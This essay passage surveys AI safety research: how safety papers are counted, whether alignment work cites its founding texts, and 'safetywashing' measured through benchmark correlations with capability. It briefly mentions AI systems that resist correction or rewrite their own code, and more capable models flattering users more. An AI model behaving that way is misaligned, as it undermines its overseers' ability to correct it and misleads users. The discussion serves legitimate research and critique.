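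Researchers on the engineering side make the scoping argument, which is that ethics research often ends in recommendations too vague to implement. For example, if a city uses software to flag possible benefit fraud, an engineer can make its error rate equal for two groups of claimants, but would not know where to start if told to make it just.

Ethics researchers have two good answers. The first is that their field has produced many practical tools, including bias tests and model cards, which are standard documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails. The second is that a specific remedy does not have to change the software. The city could give every claimant the right to see the evidence and appeal to a person, which may do more good than any adjustment to the error rates.

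The complaint about vagueness also applies to the safety side's own programmes, but a research programme can still work with a vague aim if somebody turns it into definite tasks. Russell and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had a formal definition of "beneficial", yet they listed problems that engineers could work on.

### How many safety papers there are

Counts of safety papers vary widely because people disagree about what to include. *How we define AI safety tools*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, explains that the field has no authoritative definition. The observatory's staff wrote their own and tested it by using it to label articles.

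| Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 articles |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Up to November 2023 | 383 papers |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 papers |

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that AI safety articles made up only 2 per cent of all AI research, even after their number had grown by 315 per cent in five years. They received an average of 33 citations each, about twice the average for AI articles.

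The 2025 review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh is far smaller because they read papers in full and rejected any that did not show a clear need for safe AI or that applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the rest into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on blurred images. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, which includes the problems that friendly AI researchers started with, such as systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code.

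Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. Someone who came to the field through friendly AI might see the same result as a dilution of the field. Their review can't settle which view is right, partly because they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and a search for "robust" will find many papers on noise. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on AI systems that resist correction appears.

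*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition, intended to separate the safety of frontier AI from fairness, explainability and truthfulness. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. The share classified as safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

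Four years after FLI's first beneficial AI grants, these conferences still had almost no papers on safety. Nearly all the growth came later, as large language models spread. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, a study of AI safety papers in the Scopus database from 1995 to June 2025, found a similar pattern, with 82 per cent of the papers appearing in the last five years.

The arrival of language models is a simpler explanation for most of the growth than the programme is. It is plausible that the programme trained Paul Christiano and a few others who were ready when language models arrived, but the growth would count as evidence for the programme only if there were many more such people.

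In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from several kinds of source and sorted it into five clusters. The number of articles had grown from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400. They also trained software to identify alignment research among the papers those articles cite, which would help trace the field's origins.

### Whether alignment papers cite the founding texts

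There seems to be no published count of how often current alignment papers cite machine ethics, friendly AI or the 2015 research priorities. There are only individual examples:

- *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, cites the 2005 machine ethics symposium and the Andersons. It also has a section on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Russell's group developed with some of FLI's money.
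- *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) cites both the 2015 priorities and the Andersons' work on learning moral duties from cases.
- Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose 11 influential papers as starting points for part of their 2025 review. They included the 2015 priorities and the first paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

These examples show that some researchers know the older work. They don't show how common that is, and surveys cite almost everything. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) suggests that these lines of research may have separated. It describes research on ethical behaviour in systems that learn by trial and error as having drifted some way from traditional machine ethics, and it treats safety and alignment as neighbouring fields with their own requirements.

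A proper citation study would not be very difficult:

1. Choose the founding texts of each programme, including the papers that thank FLI for money. For each one, choose a comparison paper from the same year and subject that had no connection with the programme.
2. Take a random sample of recent alignment papers, say 1,000, and collect their reference lists. Merge the different versions of each founding text, since people may cite the 2015 priorities as a letter, a preprint or a magazine article.
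3. Have two people read each citation without knowing which programme it belongs to. They should record whether the paper uses the older work's method, takes up a problem from it, or only mentions it.
4. Repeat this one generation back, because a paper may cite a recent method whose inventors cited the founding text.
5. Compare the results with those for the comparison papers.

The third step matters most. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 papers cite the 2015 priorities, but 105 of those do so only in an opening sentence about the importance of safety (these numbers are invented). The programme would then have given the field a respectable source to cite and supplied the research problem for perhaps 15 papers.

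Even this study would miss some influence. Researchers stop citing the sources of ideas once they are widely known, and few people who write about reward hacking today credit those who first raised the problem. Much of the early work on friendly AI appeared on websites, which academics tend not to cite, so the study would probably underestimate its influence more than that of the 2015 priorities, which appeared in a journal.

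### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry, that some of FLI's applicants would address safety only in name, but Ren and colleagues found a way to measure the problem.

Ren and colleagues took 26 chatbot models and combined their results on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score. The score is the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in their results. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on common safety tests. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the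 other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the correlation is 90 per cent.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with people's preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for research on scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
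| Material for research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Bias in hypothetical decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |

For comparison, two ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. Most of the tests in the top half of the table therefore measure capability about as well as tests designed for that purpose. A company could improve its score on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

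Tests of bias did much better than tests of preference alignment and scalable oversight at measuring something that does not simply improve as models get more capable. Most of the preference alignment and scalable oversight tests failed to do this, although both topics are central to safety research. The bias tests come from the concerns of AI ethics, which some safety researchers regard as too vague to build on.

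In machine ethics, more capable models did better on tests of what people consider right, but they did not behave better in the games, and they flattered users more. The Andersons' experiment with MedEthEx also tested moral knowledge rather than behaviour. Ren and colleagues' criticism of ETHICS is more credible because one of them, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create the benchmark.

Greater capability often does make AI safer. For example, a chatbot that knows more medicine will give less dangerous advice. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems have fewer random accidents, though these systems could also do more harm if misused. But they argue that companies will make models more capable anyway, so safety research should aim for improvements that would not otherwise happen. This applies the earlier counterfactual question about grants to test scores.

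Researchers who study scalable oversight have a more specific defence. They use the difficult questions in GPQA to test whether a non-expert with some help can tell which of an AI's answers are correct, so the model's own score is not what they are measuring. This defence is fair when a paper reports how well the supervision worked, but not when it reports only a higher model score. Ren and colleagues thought that existing evaluations did not separate the two.

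Nobody has worked out what share of safety papers would fail this kind of check. Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, not papers, and they chose well-known ones instead of a random sample. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed. Still, Roytburg and Miller's count of 2,874 purely safety papers may include some that mainly made models more capable, because their list of safety keywords includes "truthfulness", "scalable oversight" and "human feedback".

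Papers on real safety problems can also have weak evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) checked ten alignment papers for practices that are normal in safety engineering and found that none had independent verification of its results. With only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent. That would still be low for a field when people are supposed to use its results to decide what they can trust.

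The positive programmes are probably only slightly to blame for safetywashing. Most of the tests at issue came later, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to present a better product as a safer one. Google DeepMind, for example, reported results on a version of BBQ as a safety measure, although that version mostly tracks capability and BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison. But the programmes did help to make safety respectable, which made the label useful to companies.
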